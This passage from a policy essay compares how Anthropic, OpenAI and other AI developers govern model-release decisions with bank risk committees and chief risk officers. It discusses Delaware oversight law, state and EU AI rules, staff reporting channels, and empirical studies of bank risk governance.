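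The trust's position is also weaker than its share suggests. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Few outsiders could go to court to defend it. To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group of investors must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep them until the case ends. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) mentioned reports of a valuation above $2 trillion. At that valuation, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

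Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history, and the company must brief it regularly. But the trust still has no general power to stop a release. Outside the marginal-risk case, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, then wait for the board to act. That could take weeks, while a disputed launch may be only days away.

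### OpenAI's chain of decisions

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's commercial company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it through the power to appoint and remove all its directors, although the foundation owns only 26% of the shares. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes in safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

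On paper, OpenAI's design is stronger than Anthropic's. It gives a named body a specific power over a single release, which that body can use without finding fault with the test results. OpenAI also made the commitment to a state official, who can object if the company abandons it. Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy with its board's approval after consulting the trust.

Its weakness is that the two boards share many members. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". It helps that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Aprill also pointed out that outsiders can hardly judge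 how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

| | Large US bank | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the business | The CRO and the risk staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who protects the challenger's job | The board or its risk committee, which approves appointment, pay and removal | The policy has no rule | No published rule comparable to the banks' |
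| Who decides | Business units, within limits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who above them can stop it | The board | The board; the board and the trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major part | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who elects the directors | Usually the shareholders | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share decides the rest | The foundation elects all of them |

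### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

The safety frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 were less specific about directors. Google DeepMind's framework said an "appropriate corporate governance body" would decide what to do about a model that had reached a critical capability level, and an earlier version named internal councils of managers as examples. Meta's gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework of xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, mentioned assigning owners to particular risks. None of these documents gave a committee of outside directors the power to stop a release.

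Directors of these companies may also find it hard to overrule the people in charge. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls a majority of its votes, so if a director blocks a release he wants, he can vote that director out at the next election. Google's two founders together hold roughly half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

SaferAI, the nonprofit that argued for numerical risk tolerances, has scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The criteria include whether the board has a committee overseeing risk decisions, and whether the company has an executive risk officer and an internal audit function. The overall scores, published in 2025, ranged from 8% to 35%. Boards can use the criteria as a checklist, but the scores measure what companies have written down. OpenAI would have looked excellent on paper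 in October 2023, when its nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company and could dismiss its chief executive at will.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

The board used that authority on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave and saying that they might join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

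Employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had also told them almost nothing about its reasons. An independent review later found that the board dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of whether directors can stop a dangerous release, but it is a good test of formal power, since nobody disputed that they could legally dismiss him.

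A Harvard Law paper described by Fortune (2026) argues that OpenAI's directors hurt both the investors and the mission they were protecting. According to one remark in the article, they achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed while the board members who cared about safety, and leading safety researchers, left. This judgment depends on hindsight, because the directors could not have been sure that the staff would side with Altman, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if they had done nothing. But they seem to have had no plan for the staff's reaction.

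The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board can't use its legal power to stop a release if it only learns about the release afterwards.

Dismissing the chief executive was also a very large step. Directors who have no smaller option will put up with many releases they dislike before taking that step, and by then the dispute is about a person. A board can much more easily defend stopping one model under a rule that everybody has known for a year, such as one that blocks a release if a test team gets past the filters. Staff might still be angry, but they could see that the board was following the rule.

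The same problem could arise at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power is to change the directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the trust agreement was public, drew the comparison with OpenAI and warned against assuming that real power in an AI company matches "what's on paper". The agreement has since become public, which answers some of the critique's doubts about the text, but nobody has yet seen the trust oppose the founders over a valuable model.

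### What Delaware law requires of directors

Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have gradually defined how much directors must do to learn about dangers.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement with shareholders who had sued the directors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called this kind of claim possibly the hardest to win in corporate law. The state's Supreme Court later held that directors can breach the duty in two ways, by completely failing to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it.

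For two decades courts threw out most claims that directors had failed to oversee their company. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors go ahead. According to the complaint, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that they told the directors. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

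The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders' complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, didn't discuss the subject regularly and had no way for employees' safety complaints to reach it. The directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. After the court allowed the claim to go forward, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an ombudsperson employees could take concerns to.

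No court appears to have applied these cases to a frontier AI developer. If one did, it would probably treat catastrophic risk as mission critical, since the developers themselves describe it as a central concern. The directors would want to point to a committee, a regular place on the agenda, a rule requiring managers to report warnings, and minutes showing that directors discussed them. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, so a chief executive who hid a warning could also be liable.

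The duty does not ensure good decisions, because directors who receive a clear warning, discuss it and release the model anyway in good faith will usually not be liable for breaching it. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any money recovered normally goes to the company and not to the people who were hurt.

Directors of a public benefit corporation can give more weight to the people the company materially affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that they may pursue those people's interests and a stated public purpose together with profit. This protects a board that delays a profitable model but does little to force a delay, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these aims, and courts give directors wide discretion.

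### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require a board committee, a chief risk officer or a veto over releases.

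New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. It requires companies to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, which can be sooner than a company's own deadline for telling its board.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much closer to the bank model. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for a body such as a board risk committee to oversee serious risks. It also calls for an internal audit function or something equivalent, and for an executive, such as a CRO, who supports and monitors risk management but is not also responsible for research or product development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. The company then called xAI signed only the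 safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Anthropic keeps its legal duties apart from its scaling policy and lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside it (Anthropic, 2026). One advantage is that the voluntary policy can go further than the law. But a board that oversees both documents should ask which one staff will follow when they differ, and the answer should be the stricter one.

### A veto or advice

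Some people would give the chief risk officer (CRO) a veto over releases. The CRO would not have to persuade anyone under deadline pressure, and the chief executive could not quietly overrule them. The main argument against a veto is that the CRO would become responsible for every release they approved, and might find it awkward to report later that a model was dangerous. Product teams might also stop worrying about risks they expect the CRO to catch.

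A veto also depends on the job security of the person who holds it. The Responsible Scaling Officer seems to have a veto already, since Anthropic requires that officer and the chief executive to approve the risk report. But if the chief executive can replace the officer, the chief executive could get around the veto by doing so. The banks' rules on appointment, pay and removal are therefore more urgent for an AI developer than deciding whether the officer should have a veto or only give advice.

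A reasonable compromise would be to let the CRO stop any release for 14 days without anyone's agreement. The chief executive could argue against the hold to the board's risk committee, but only the committee could end it early or extend it. The hold would cover cases in which the CRO is worried but no red threshold has been crossed. When a red threshold is crossed, the sample protocol already stops the release until staff fix the problem or the full board grants a waiver.

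A hold costs less than a director might fear. If the invented 90-day, $2 billion delay cost the same amount each day, a 14-day hold would cost about $310 million. Against a possible $5 trillion of public harm, the hold would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 16,000. But a CRO who carelessly ordered four holds a year would waste more than $1.2 billion, and directors could reasonably replace that person. They should decide this in the committee, with the CRO present to respond, and record their reasons.

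The committee also needs its own evidence. In another invented example, a developer's executives stop 60% of the releases that should be stopped. A committee that judges equally well from independent evidence would catch 60% of the rest, for a total of 84%. If the committee read only the executives' summary, it might catch just 10% of the rest, for a total of 64%. A second review would also stop more safe releases. If the executives and the committee each wrongly stopped 5% of them, together they would stop almost 10%.

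Directors therefore need the test results early enough to read them before the launch. A developer could send them ten working days ahead for any model that has reached a capability threshold, and the release should wait until the committee approves it. The many smaller releases far below any threshold can go ahead unless the committee objects, so that directors don't spend their time approving minor updates.

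Sharma suggested that companies specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work restarts and who may override it. The restart condition is easy to forget, but without one a pause tends to end when people get tired of it.

### Independence or expertise

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have impressive careers, mostly outside AI safety. As of October they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty. The prospectus lists AI safety among the trust's areas of expertise, but Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

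That criticism is fair, though Bernanke knows better than almost anyone how financial regulators missed a catastrophe, and Stubbs has run large scientific projects. None of them needs to design a test of a model's abilities, but at least one member needs to be able to recognize a bad test. Otherwise, the trust or committee will depend on the company's staff to point it out.

The people who know most about frontier models tend to have worked for a developer, or hope to. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is unusually well placed to question its staff. A strict rule against former employees would have excluded him, unlike the bank rule, which bars only recent employees from chairing the committee.

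Trustees can also lose their independence after they are appointed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reported. There is no sign that he favored the company while he was a trustee. But trustees who might later want a senior job have a reason not to annoy the people who would offer it. The bank rule covers where a chair has worked in the previous three years. A developer could also bar trustees and risk committee members from taking a paid job at the company for three years after they leave.

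Frazier called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and the company's founders helped choose the first trustees. A company can reduce the gamble by dividing the roles. The chair should be independent, as at a bank, and at least one member should have personally tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The committee should also have a budget to hire its own specialists, whom the chair chooses and the company's managers cannot dismiss. JPMorgan's risk committee in 2012, whose members included a museum president, could have used such a specialist to ask why the value at risk had halved.

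### What staff can report past their managers

Even a well-protected CRO may be wrong, or may be the problem. Directors need a route for warnings that doesn't pass through that person.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously or under their own names. The recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not work under that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, and the executive who receives reports may work for the chief executive. Sending reports about any senior executive straight to the chair of the risk committee would easily close this gap.

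Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the policy, which is sensible because people are often unsure what counts as a violation. The company shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so a large group can notice if the public version leaves out something important. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing a company, in ways that could stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI had to drop such terms in 2024 after former employees revealed that the company could threaten to take back their shares.

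SB 53 requires some of this. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel to employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of covered employees. An engineer on a sales tool who comes across a hidden test result might not qualify, so a board should open the channel to everyone, including contractors.

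Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If three people saw a result, the chief executive can probably guess which of them reported it. The committee could therefore talk to staff whether or not anyone has complained. Each quarter, its chair could pick five of the company's 50 testers at random and meet each of them without their managers, so that a meeting would reveal nothing about who had raised a problem. If three of the 50 knew about a hidden result, the chair would have about a 28% chance of meeting at least one of them in a quarter and 73% over a year. A manager who wanted to hide a bad result for a year would therefore probably need at least one of them to conceal it from a director. These meetings are too slow for an urgent danger, which still needs the direct channel.

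## Whether the bank reforms reduced risk

A board that copies the banks' committees, officers and reporting lines assumes that they work. The Dodd-Frank Act let researchers test this, because it forced some large banks to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer (CRO) that other large banks already had. If these arrangements reduce risk, the banks that had to add them should have become safer compared with the rest, but researchers mostly did not find that effect.

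### Banks that had to add a committee

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 listed banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in two similar groups over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Of the 52 banks that stayed above $10 billion in assets, the original threshold for a mandatory risk committee, 14 had to add a committee and 38 already had one. Above $50 billion, the threshold for a mandatory chief risk officer, four banks had to appoint one and 19 already had one.

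The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They also averaged its losses on the worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 13 days. After 2010 the daily swings shrank in both groups, and by more at the banks that already had committees, though chance could easily explain the difference. Banks that had to appoint a CRO became relatively riskier, by about 23% of the typical bank's volatility. But this result rests on four banks, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the crisis years 2008 and 2009.

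Their second method compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line. A bank with $9 billion of assets is much like one with $11 billion, but the law applied only to the larger one, so a sudden drop in risk at the line would suggest that committees help. They found no such drop. They could not run the same test for CROs, because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion line. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), reports no evidence overall that a committee or a CRO affected a bank's risk.

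Fourteen banks is a small group, so the tests could have missed an effect. A rough estimate treats each bank as one observation and measures effects in standard deviations, the usual spread in how much banks' risk changed. With 14 banks compared against 38, a committee would have to cut risk by nearly 0.9 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With four compared against 19, a CRO would have to cut it by about 1.5. The actual tests could detect smaller effects, because the researchers had several years of data for each bank and adjusted for differences among them, but they could still have missed a modest benefit.

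Another group of finance researchers followed large listed banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared those that added a committee before 2010 with those that added one afterwards, when the law required it. The banks that added one because of the law showed no significant change in risk or performance. After the banks that had acted voluntarily set up a committee, their shares lost less on the worst days but moved more from day to day, and their return on equity fell.

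Among banks that set up risk committees voluntarily, raising the share of experts on the committee from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans of about 0.25% of assets, compared with an average of 0.5% at banks with committees. Banks with more experts also earned more for their shareholders relative to the risk they took. The definition of an expert was broad, covering anyone who had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. At banks that set up committees because the law required it, having more experts was associated with both higher profits and higher loan losses.

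The same researchers also checked whether risk committees had helped during the crisis. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their data with more than $10 billion of assets had one. In 2007 and 2008, those 24 banks' share prices were just as volatile as those of the other 37, their loan losses were similar, and they earned slightly less on their assets.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

The results look better for banks whose risk staff had high standing within the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank yearly on six measures, including whether the chief risk officer (CRO) was an executive officer, how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

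On the worst 5% of days, the average bank's shares lost 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, that loss was between 5.4% and 13.2% smaller the following year, depending on the method. A 4.7% loss would shrink to between 4.4% and 4.1%, a real but modest difference that a shareholder would probably not notice. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They seemed to have bought fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that result disappeared once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them.

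Cautious banks may choose both lower risks and stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in culture. This method gave the larger of the two estimates. It can't remove changes in culture, such as when a bank has a bad year, cuts its risks and promotes its risk officer all at once. They thought that culture and strong risk officers were probably both important in practice and that their effects were very hard to separate, though further tests suggested that changes in culture could not account for the whole effect.

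They also found that banks do not necessarily learn from a bad experience. The banks whose shares fell hardest during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen them any faster.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) reported to. They had basic data on 372 banks but knew the reporting line at only about 85 of them, mostly large ones. From July 2007 to December 2008, shareholders lost less at banks whose CRO reported directly to the board, and more at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive. Their other measures of risk governance, such as whether a bank had a risk committee, mostly made no clear difference.

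That is the best statistical support for giving a CRO a reporting line to the board, but it is weak. Boards that require the CRO to report to them may be more attentive in other ways, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not correct for this statistically. They also measured losses to shareholders, not risk to anyone else. Their comparison does not show whether the dual reporting line that American rules now require works as well as a line to the board alone.

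Directors should remember in good years that a powerful chief risk officer who holds a bank back during a boom may lower its returns, and shareholders may mark down its shares as a result. The benefit appears only in a crisis, so investors can spend years thinking the appointment was a mistake.

The evidence on written risk appetite is thinner still. Gontarek's doctoral thesis, *Risk Governance* (2017), was by its own account the first known statistical study of the subject. Gontarek found that US bank holding companies whose boards had approved a risk appetite performed better on several measures and lost less on their loans, while having a risk committee made little difference. Gontarek thought this was a convincing reason for banks to adopt risk appetite statements immediately. The statements may help, but well-run banks may also be more likely to write them.

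### When the risk officer wants more risk

The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), argued that chief risk officers (CROs) had encouraged some of the trading that got banks into trouble. They examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell then worked. Banks with a CRO used more of the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives, but not more of the older, simpler ones, such as futures.

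JPMorgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008. This example alone proves little, because the whole market boomed in those years and JPMorgan came through 2008 better than most of its rivals. A bank might also appoint a CRO because it plans to expand in derivatives. Holding more derivatives doesn't necessarily mean losing more money, since some of them offset other risks.

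Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations, which are more useful to a board than the totals. The first is that risk managers, who had lost influence in the calm 1990s, won it back by presenting themselves as people who could increase profits for a given amount of risk. When banks promoted them, many saw derivatives as a good way to do that. The second is moral licensing, in which doing something virtuous makes people feel free to behave worse. Once a bank had a senior risk officer, other managers may have felt less need to police their own risks.

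The pattern didn't hold in Canada, where many banks also appointed CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell said she did not know whether Canadian CROs had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors had kept them in check.

### The rest of the reforms

Risk committees were a small part of what changed after 2008. Congress and regulators also required banks to undergo stress tests and hold more capital and more assets that are easy to sell, and restricted their trading for their own profit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that share-price swings fell by about one standard deviation after the Dodd-Frank Act, both at banks that had to add a committee and at those that already had one. Some of that drop came from the end of the crisis, and some may have come from the other reforms, so the package as a whole could have reduced risk even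 if the committees added nothing.

Evidence from loosening the rules also suggests that the reforms had reduced risk. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, compared 20 banks that the 2018 law released from many of the stricter standards with 71 smaller ones, from 2015 to early 2020. They tracked risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. After the law changed, this total grew about two percentage points a quarter faster at the released banks than at the others, when average growth was about 2.5% a quarter. At that pace, a released bank's total would be about 8% higher after a year than it otherwise would have been. The released banks also became more profitable and spent less on compliance.

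Chronopoulos and colleagues list the requirement to have a chief risk officer (CRO) among the rules that Congress lifted. But the Federal Reserve still requires a CRO and a risk committee at banks with at least $50 billion in assets, so most of the banks that Congress released probably kept theirs. If so, risk grew faster at banks that still had both but no longer faced the same tests of their capital and cash.

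The extra growth was smaller at banks with better governance scores, which is mildly encouraging for directors. But the scores came from a commercial rating that also covers subjects such as takeover defenses and social responsibility, so they can't show that good risk committees limited the growth.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers counted. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive had the word "risk" in their title. They could check whether a risk committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but they could not judge from public documents whether its members understood risk or whether the CRO really reported to it. Ellul and Yerramilli used definitions so broad that every bank in their data had some committee responsible for risk in every year, and every bank had a CRO by 2008.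 Their results therefore can't show whether a bank should have a CRO or a risk committee, only that banks did better when the people in these roles had more standing. The two sets of findings are compatible if a title has little effect compared with authority.

Banks that chose to set up a risk committee also differ from banks that were required to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 banks are careful and lose 2% of their loans in a bad year, while the other 60 lose 4%. The careful banks all set up risk committees, but the committees have no effect on losses. Banks with committees would lose half as much of their loans as banks without them, yet requiring the other 60 to add committees would leave their losses at 4%.

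This is close to what the researchers found for expert committees. But the numbers would be the same if committees worked only when directors wanted them. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), LeBow College of Business's summary of Balasubramanyan and colleagues' work, similarly suggests that the banks that stood to benefit already had a committee and a CRO before the law required them. Setting up a committee voluntarily isn't enough either. An earlier study by Chris Hines and Gary Peters, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite, concluded that committees set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

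Under either explanation, an AI developer's board should not count a committee as a safeguard if it added the committee only because a regulator or an investor expected one. Under the more hopeful explanation, a board that wants the committee to find problems, and appoints people who can, has some chance of benefiting.

### What share prices can say about disasters

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary bad outcomes, such as volatile shares and unpaid loans. A share price can reflect only what investors know. While Citigroup was accumulating its mortgage securities, outsiders did not know how large the positions were, so a researcher measuring the bank's risk from its share price would have found it low. In a quiet year, a measure based on the worst 5% of trading days also reveals little about the risk of extreme losses, because even the 13 worst days are mild.

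Share price swings and severe losses can move in opposite directions, as they did at the banks that set up risk committees voluntarily. A company that promptly tells investors about its dangers may have a more volatile share price than one that hides them until they cause serious harm. Directors who judged their risk function by share price volatility would reward the second company's behavior.

The samples also leave out some of the worst cases. Balasubramanyan and colleagues dropped banks that failed or that other companies bought, and Chronopoulos and colleagues kept only banks with complete data for the whole period. This is partly practical, since a failed bank has no share price to study. But these methods cannot detect whether risk committees prevent bank failures, which is part of their purpose.

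Including the failures would not have helped much. Suppose banks without a good committee each fail on average once in 100 years, and a good committee halves that rate. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 980 observations, each covering one bank for one year. If half came from each kind of bank, we would expect about five failures among banks without a good committee and two or three among the others, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Six frontier AI developers would need about 163 years to provide as many observations.

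Shareholders' losses are also a poor measure of harm to the public. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer worth $500 billion could cause $5 trillion of harm, but its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a public market, and the share prices of Alphabet and Meta depend largely on advertising. A board that wants to know whether its oversight is improving will have to track things that happen often, such as how many hours staff take to report a failed test.

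### What committee chairs say they do

The researchers who compared volunteers with other banks also interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, including 14 at banks, for more than two hours each on average. The chairs said their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for or responding to inspections. The burden was heaviest at the largest banks, especially those subject to stress tests.

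Eighteen of the 19 answered a question about whom they mainly dealt with, and all 18 named the CRO. They valued being able to speak by telephone with the CRO without going through the chief executive. None described a chief executive trying to prevent this. The researchers took these contacts as evidence that the committees were not rubber stamps.

The chairs reported little disagreement between their committees and managers about risk policy, rating its frequency at 1.7 on average on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the highest). They were describing their own work, and people who agree to a two-hour interview about it are probably more engaged than most. Managers may improve their proposals before the meeting because they expect hard questions, or the committees may accept most of what they receive. A board can tell the difference by keeping a list of proposals that managers changed or withdrew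 after the committee questioned them, and the directors should worry if the list is empty after a year.

The researchers also had two AI models, from OpenAI and Google, read the transcripts of the 14 bank interviews and answer yes-or-no questions. Both found evidence in nearly every interview that the chair spoke to the CRO without the chief executive present, outside meetings, and about more than the agenda. Directors' contact with the CRO's staff was less common. Only six to eight transcripts contained clear evidence either way, and about two-thirds of those showed that directors had spoken to the staff directly.

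The models gave different results on whether committees had enough time for new and developing risks. Of the transcripts each model classified as giving an answer, one model classified 38% as yes and the other 75%. The researchers concluded that it was unclear whether regulation was crowding out attention to new risks. In their own reading, the burden varied greatly from bank to bank.

### What carries over to an AI developer

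The findings about standing are the easiest to apply because a board can check its own company against Ellul and Yerramilli's six items in an afternoon. The middle column below shows how the large banks did from 1995 to 2010, counting each bank once per year.

| Item in the score | At the banks | Question for an AI developer's board |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has a CRO or equivalent | 81% | Is one person responsible for catastrophic risk across every model and team? |
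| The CRO is an executive officer | 40% | Does that person rank level with the head of product? |
| The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 21% | Is the pay close to that of the executives who launch models? |
| The CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31% on average | Does any of the pay depend on launches? |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% | Has any independent member tested models for dangerous abilities? |
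| The committee meets more often than the average bank's | 44% | Does it meet before every major release? |

The items on the list are signs of a CRO's influence and may not cause it. The banks could not have been trying to score well, because the index did not yet exist. But a developer that knew about the list could satisfy most of it by giving a loyal insider a raise, and its directors would learn nothing. The questions are useful mainly when the answer is no, because a CRO who ranks and earns far below the head of product will probably lose an argument with that person.

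The finding about CROs and derivatives is a reason to define the CRO's job carefully. A bank can reasonably ask its CRO to help it earn more for each unit of risk. At an AI developer, most of the loss would fall on the public, so the CRO should not weigh that loss against the company's revenue. The CRO's targets should not include revenue, market share or launch dates.

A board can also plan its risk committee's time in advance. Suppose a developer's risk committee meets six times a year for three hours each and spends half of that time on compliance, as the banks' chairs did. If the company tracks ten threat pathways, the remaining nine hours allow 54 minutes a year for each. The audit committee could review much of the paperwork that California's and New York's AI laws and the European code of practice will produce. The risk committee's chair can also put the most worrying test result first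 on the agenda, so that compliance gets cut when a meeting runs over.

Moral licensing is harder to spot, but a board can look for it. Before appointing a CRO, directors could ask the heads of the product and research teams to list every release or experiment they delayed or changed in the past year because of a danger they had noticed themselves. They could ask again a year later. If the teams caught 12 such problems before the appointment and only three afterwards, there may have been fewer dangers, or the teams may have started leaving them to the CRO. The directors could find out which by asking the CRO's staff how many problems reached them that the teams should have caught first.

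## Designing the board's report on catastrophic risk

A respected CRO and an attentive committee still depend on what managers send to directors. Directors judge the company's catastrophic risk from the regular board risk report. Banks have spent more than a decade trying to improve their own risk reports, with mixed results.

### What banks learned about informing directors

The 2008 crisis exposed failures in how banks reported risk. The Basel Committee responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239, which sets out 11 principles for banks and three for their supervisors. Five of these principles concern the reports themselves, including their accuracy, clarity and frequency.

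Much of the committee's detail suits an AI developer. The board decides what it needs to know and should tell managers when a report falls short. Reports should include forecasts and the progress of actions the board has already agreed. Staff may leave something out only if it would not affect a decision. The committee also expects reports to contain more explanation the more senior their readers are, because the figures that reach directors combine so many others. Sending busy directors a few numbers without commentary does not meet that expectation.

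The principles let banks use expert judgment in place of complete data only in exceptional cases, and staff must record how they reached each judgment so that an independent reviewer can check it. At an AI developer, judgment is often the only basis for an estimate, so nearly every estimate needs that record.

Banks have found all this hard. The first group of global banks was supposed to comply by January 2016. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) found that two of the 31 banks it assessed fully met every principle, based on data from June 2022. No single principle was fully in place at all 31. Average ratings for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, though tougher inspections may explain some of the drop. The committee blamed fragmented computer systems, as well as improvement programs that had too little funding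 and board attention.

The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017), which drew on a review lasting several years, found that the quantity and complexity of information could overwhelm directors, who also depended on managers for its quality. Supervisors had added to the load with more than 170 expectations of boards in 27 of the Federal Reserve's own letters.

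The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors’ Effectiveness*, issued in February 2021 for companies with at least $100 billion in assets, describes how a good board gets the information it needs. Directors tell managers what information they want and complain when it is poor. Independent directors help set the agenda. Directors also seek information between meetings, including from staff who rank below the chief executive's direct reports.

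*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) reports that the average set of papers for a board meeting was 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019. Directors reportedly spend about four hours reading them, or 65 seconds a page. Of the directors and governance staff surveyed, 63% were not confident that anyone had fully read and digested the papers. Clear writing isn't enough, since three-quarters found the papers easy to read but only 45% thought they helped the board have focused conversations.

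Board Intelligence and NACD's *Board Packs* (2024) found that only 13% of directors on American boards rated their papers "extremely effective". Board Intelligence, which helped produce both surveys, sells software for preparing board papers, so it has an interest in finding them bad. The surveys also measure opinions and do not show that directors make better decisions with shorter papers, although it is hard to see how anyone could challenge a document at 65 seconds a page.

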